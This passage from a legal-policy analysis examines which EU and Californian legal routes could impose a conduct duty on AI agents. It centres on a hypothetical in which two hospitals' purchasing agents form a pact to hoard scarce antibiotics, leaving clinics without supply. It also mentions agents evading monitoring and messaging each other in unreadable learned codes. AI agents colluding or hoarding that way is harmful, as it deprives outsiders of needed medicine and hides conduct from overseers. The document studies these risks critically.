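The AI Office has further powers over developer A's agent, because the same company makes both the agent and the model. Under the Digital Omnibus (final text in Council of the EU, 2026), the office can investigate such a system and inspect the company's premises in the EU. If the company offers commitments during the investigation, the office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. A commitment never to reserve more medicine than a hospital needs would be precise enough to enforce. However, the office must first have reasonable grounds to suspect that the company has broken the Act, and the commitment must serve compliance with the Act. An ordinary purchasing agent is not usually a high-risk system,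 so the Act places few duties on its provider that the provider could break.

One of those few duties affects how agents treat one another as a side effect. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Nugteren describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that cover providers who cannot reliably tell whether their agent will deal with a person. The agent would have to disclose that it is artificial wherever contact with a person is likely. An agent that negotiates by email would therefore often have to disclose this to other agents too. In the hypothetical, both agents would have disclosed that they were artificial and still made the same pact.

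Revising the code of practice would not require proof of harm. Under Article 56(8), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. A new version could require every signatory to test for collusion, or to include in its model specification a rule on pacts between agents. But companies can decline to sign, as Meta did with the present version, and a stricter text might deter others. The Commission could previously approve a code through a binding legal act, but the Omnibus removed that power in July 2026 on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and formal approval was not strictly necessary.

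Common rules under Article 56(9) would also bind companies that never signed the code. The Commission may adopt them if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deems the code inadequate. Since the code came out in July 2025, only the second condition can still apply. The deadline seems to govern only the first condition, though a provider might argue that it governs both and that the Commission can no longer act. The sentence repeats "if" before the second condition, which suggests that the deadline does not extend to it. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission also regularly evaluates whether codes achieve their objectives, which would be of little use if it could never act on a bad result.

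The Commission has already judged the code adequate and would have to reverse that judgment, which is the greater obstacle. The incidents of 2026 might give it grounds, but companies have built their compliance programmes on the code, and Article 56(9) does not make clear whether the Commission could fill one gap and leave the rest in place. Common rules may also only implement the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could plausibly write that a provider has not mitigated the risk of loss of control unless its model refuses to help other agents evade monitoring, but it could not write a rule about sharing medicine during shortages unless those shortages amounted to a systemic risk.

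A harmonised standard is voluntary, but companies gain more legally from following one than from following the code. If a model conforms to a standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its provider meets the duties the standard covers, according to SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024). Following the code creates no such presumption. A standard could also include details too technical for a statute, such as how an agent should answer a proposal to reserve stock jointly.

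No such standard seems close. The drafts that Nannini and colleagues examined in early 2026 were for high-risk systems, and only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The draft on risk management takes a system's autonomy into account, but that falls short of a rule on how agents deal with one another. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. Developers A and B would both have experts to send to the drafting committee, but the clinics probably would not.

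The Commission could also bring more agents under the Act's high-risk rules without a new law. Nugteren suggests that it consider adding agents above a certain level of autonomy or capability to the list of high-risk uses. She would also look at whether an agent can start actions unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. Both purchasing agents might qualify. Their providers would then have to assess foreseeable risks before release and, under Article 72(2), analyse interactions with other AI systems afterwards. These duties would start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. They would not require either provider to make its agent refuse the pact, although a provider that knew of the danger would have to manage it.

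### Routes outside the AI Act

The other routes depend on claims by injured people, action by state officials, or private agreement:

| Route | Whom it binds | What the claimant must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The agent's manufacturer and the maker of a defective component | A defect, a listed kind of damage and a causal link, but no fault | Compensation |
| Negligence | Anyone with a duty to take care | Carelessness that caused the harm | Damages |
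| Published promises | The company that made the promise | A promise specific enough to break, or a misleading statement | Penalties or court orders |
| Unfair-practices law | Businesses | An unlawful or unfair practice and, for most private claimants in California, a loss of their own | Court orders and sometimes repayment |
| Marketplace terms | Members that accepted the terms | A breach of the terms | Cancelled orders, suspension or agreed damages |

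### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) notes that it covers AI systems and software as a service. The directive's text (Council of the EU, 2024) treats a substantially modified product as new, including one changed by an update or its own continuous learning. An agent released before December 2026 could therefore come under the directive later.

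The twenty patients could sue under the directive, but the clinics could not, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death or personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for business, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive therefore doesn't cover the €300,000 or overpayments by customers of colluding pricing agents. The patients' compensation would not be capped, and they would not need to show that any company had been careless.

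They would need to show that at least one agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(d), courts must consider how other products could foreseeably affect a product if they are likely to be "used together with" it, for example through a connection between them. Developer A's agent raised its order from 3,000 to 5,000 because the start-up's agent had made a pact with it. This effect of one product on another was foreseeable if developer A designed its agent to negotiate with strangers' agents.

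The words "used together with" are less helpful to the patients. The directive's example is a smart home, where one person deliberately connects several devices. Two hospital groups that run separate agents are not obviously using them together. The provision also concerns how other products affect the allegedly defective one, whereas the patients complain about what the agents did to people outside. Neither problem rules out a claim, because courts must consider all the circumstances and the provision is only one example. According to the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

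The hardest question is whether buying too much medicine makes an agent unsafe. The patients may have a claim even though they have no connection with the agents, since a product such as a car can be unsafe for pedestrians as well as for its driver. But a human buyer who placed the same orders probably would not have broken any safety rule, and the manufacturers would argue that the public has no right to expect more restraint from software. The patients could reply that one human buyer cannot make the same mistake at a thousand hospitals on the same day. No court has decided such a case under the new directive.

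If an agent were defective, several provisions would help the patients' case. Once the patients had made their claim plausible, a court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if a company refused. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the patients would only have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and would not have to explain how the AI worked. The companies could rebut these presumptions, but their liability would not be reduced if a third party also contributed to the damage, for example if the wholesaler should have rationed its stock.

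Under the directive, the start-up would be liable for its agent. Developer B would be liable too if its model, a component of the agent, was defective and made the agent defective. Developer B could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the start-up's design or instructions. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patients could collect the whole amount from whichever company could pay.

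A bold lawyer could argue that developer A's agent is a "component" of the start-up's. The definition covers items "inter-connected with" a product, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components whose connection it authorised. The preamble gives the example of a television maker that remains liable for another company's video app, even though the viewer downloads it later. If the start-up built its agent to connect with any agent it met, it arguably authorised the connection. This reading would avoid the problem Srinivasan finds in American law, where rules on component parts assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. But it would make each agent a component of the other, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word.

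The companies could also argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the company had it, and researchers have already published experiments on agents that drain shared resources. A manufacturer can avoid liability too if it never put the product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, whom Soares interviewed, points to the related argument that a product left its maker's control against the maker's will, but he doubts that "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company. Neither of these last two arguments would help here, because both companies sold their agents on purpose.

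Product liability claims would be much stronger if a conduct requirement already existed. A court presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the preamble, this includes a product that cannot keep the records the law requires. If a safety rule had limited how much medicine an agent could reserve, the patients would only have had to show that the agent exceeded the limit, and the companies would have had to explain why their agents were safe anyway.

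### Negligence

In California the patients could sue developer A for negligence instead. They would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused their injuries. AB 316 would stop developer A from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it does not define reasonable care for a developer. If developer A had seen its agent hoard supplies in tests and released it unchanged, the patients would have a good case. If it had never run such a test, they would have to prove that a careful company would have done so, even though few companies do.

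The clinics would again be worse off. With some exceptions, American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the clinics might recover nothing even from a careless company.

Proving who caused what can also be difficult. Nugteren cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which AI models tried to identify which agent had caused a group's failure. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and remained uncertain about 15–30% of cases. The medicine case is easier because the orders show who bought what, but the earlier messages might still leave doubt about which agent first suggested the pact. A court might want to know that before dividing the blame.

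### Published promises

A developer's own promises are easier to enforce when they are specific. Suppose developer A had written in its model specification that its agents "will not reserve more of a scarce medicine than their owner needs", and its agent reserved 2,000 doses more than its owner needed. If the promise was part of a framework that SB 53 requires, California could seek a penalty for the breach. If it was not, a state might still sue under consumer law, arguing that the company had misled its customers.

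States are already bringing claims about safety statements. In a June 2026 complaint against OpenAI, Florida's Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the remedies Florida seeks, including an order to comply with that law and findings that OpenAI created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care to consumers. In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, but the judge had not ruled by mid-November.

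These cases concern what a company told its users and what happened to those users. The clinics and their patients were not users of either agent, and they probably never read developer A's specification. A state could sue on the public's behalf without showing that they had read it, but it would still have to prove that the company made a misleading statement. As under SB 53, developer B would not be liable because it promised nothing.

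### Unfair-practices law

California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, can apply even if a company has made no promise. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names the nonprofits as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

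Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the suit relies on past incidents and potential future harm. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the companies of violating California's public policy on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The complaint also cites the state's ban on defendants blaming harm on an AI's autonomy. The nonprofits want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best current model.

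Such a broad law is attractive to anyone who wants a conduct requirement, because a court can order a business to change a practice before Congress or the state legislature has written a rule about agents. A claimant could ask a court to order developers A and B to stop selling agents that reserve medicine jointly. That order would be far narrower than what the nonprofits want, and a judge might find it easier to grant and supervise.

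The nonprofits' order would not have prevented the shortage, because the two agents needed no new capability to make their pact and a freeze on more capable models would not have stopped them. The pact would also be harder to fit under the policies that the nonprofits cite. A break-in by an agent violates computer-crime law, but no equally clear policy forbids a hospital from stocking up on antibiotics. The best argument for applying the policies would be that the pact endangered public health.

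Private claimants under this law normally have to show that they lost money or property themselves. The clinics could show this more easily than the nonprofits, because they would have invoices, while the nonprofits say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. But the law generally lets private claimants recover only what the defendant took from them, and the clinics paid their €300,000 to foreign suppliers, not to the developers. The clinics might therefore win an injunction without getting their money back.

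### Terms set by marketplaces and protocols

The wholesaler could have prevented most of the harm with a sentence in its terms of sale barring each buyer's agent from ordering more than 110% of the buyer's usual monthly need while stocks were short. The two hospital groups could then have ordered at most 3,300 doses each, leaving 3,400 for the clinics instead of none. The wholesaler's software could have rejected any larger order automatically, without anyone having to determine whether the agents had made a pact.

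This route is quick and can be very precise. However, the terms bind the hospital groups and not the developers, unless a marketplace also admits only agents that their developers have certified. The patients are not parties to the contract and normally couldn't enforce it. The wholesaler also has to want such a rule, but it sold all 10,000 doses anyway, and a competitor without a limit might attract the biggest customers. If the agents could buy from five wholesalers, each wholesaler would see only part of their orders.

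Communication protocols cover more agents but give less control over their behavior. Srinivasan mentions Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which define how agents exchange information across company boundaries. A protocol can make agents identify themselves, because other agents can reject messages that lack an identity. It cannot easily stop an agent from buying too much, because an order for 5,000 doses has the same format as an order for 3,000. If anyone can use a protocol without signing a contract, its users have not agreed to any terms about conduct.

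### Objections to a conduct duty

Developers can reasonably object that deployers are better placed to prevent such harm. The hospital groups knew how much medicine they needed, gave the agents an instruction without limits and could have required approval for large orders. Developer B did not know that its model was buying antibiotics. These facts support a duty on deployers, but there is still a case for one on developers. The agents came up with the pact themselves when they filled a gap in their instructions, and they would have the same tendency when working for every other customer. The hospital groups also benefited from the extra stock, so they had little reason to look for the problem.

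The law can divide this duty between developers and deployers. Developers would answer for what an agent does when its instructions say nothing about other people's needs, and deployers would answer for instructions to ignore those needs. Some instructions would still be hard to classify, such as telling a purchasing agent to "never run out", which is close to telling it to hoard. A court would have to decide whether a sensible human purchaser would have taken the instruction that way.

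A stronger objection is that methods for measuring cooperation are immature. Since an agent's results can change with its partners and its prompt, a general score for cooperation would be unfair to developers and easy to manipulate. But a limit on orders needs no such score, because an inspector can compare 5,000 with 3,300. Nugteren wants standards tested in practical pilots before they become binding, but she also cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Lawmakers could heed both points by starting where harm is easy to count. They would have to leave out cases with no agreed baseline, such as two agents haggling over a used car.

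A third concern is that a duty to cooperate would make collusion easier. The medicine case supports this, because the agents there cooperated very well with each other. Their pact would have fully complied with a law that told them to share information, keep their promises and help other agents in need. A duty therefore has to protect outsiders first, and it should not require competitors' agents to share stock levels or prices. Some danger remains even then, because agents that learn to make fair agreements also learn much of what they need to make unfair ones.

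Finally, developers that write a joint standard might face antitrust claims, because they compete with one another and an agreement about what their agents will refuse to do limits what each can sell. A small developer could complain that the large ones had designed a test that only they could afford. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are generally favourable to standards that result from an open and transparent process, are accessible on fair terms and leave companies free not to comply, but a binding standard would not meet the last condition.

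A public authority can remove much of this difficulty by making the rule itself, because developers would then be obeying the law and would not need to agree on anything. Common rules under Article 56(9) have this advantage over a private pact among laboratories. Where no authority has the power to act, developers could still share test methods and let each company set its own limits. This should carry less risk than agreeing on the limits, though it would also protect outsiders less.

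### The least a duty would have to specify

A duty that could have prevented the shortage would need to settle at least these seven points:

1. The situations it covers. Here it could be purchases of medicines on an official shortage list. A rule for all purchases would need a different limit for almost every product.
2. The person or company responsible. The agent's supplier could answer for an excessive order, along with the model's developer if the model ignored a limit that the supplier had set. The hospital group would answer if it switched the limit off or gave false figures for its needs.
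3. The required behaviour. The agent must not order more than 110% of its owner's average monthly use over the past year. This applies whether or not it has an agreement with another agent, so silent coordination is no way round it.
4. The outsiders it protects and the baseline for harm to them. The 110% limit assumes that each buyer may keep roughly its usual share. The clinics would still be 600 doses short if both agents ordered the maximum, and lawmakers would have to accept that or choose a lower figure.
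5. The exceptions. An epidemic can double a hospital's real needs overnight, so a named employee should be able to approve a larger order and record the reason.
6. The evidence. The supplier must keep the agent's orders and its messages to other agents in a form that people can read. Srinivasan notes that a project called OpenTelemetry has already published conventions for recording what agents do, so the technical work need not start from nothing. Readability needs its own requirement because, as Nugteren observes, agents increasingly exchange information in learned codes instead of ordinary text.
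7. The consequence and the unit for counting it. A penalty for each order would depend on how the agent happened to split its purchases. A penalty of €100 for each excess dose would cost €170,000 for each agent (1,700 × €100), or €340,000 in total, which is slightly more than the clinics spent.
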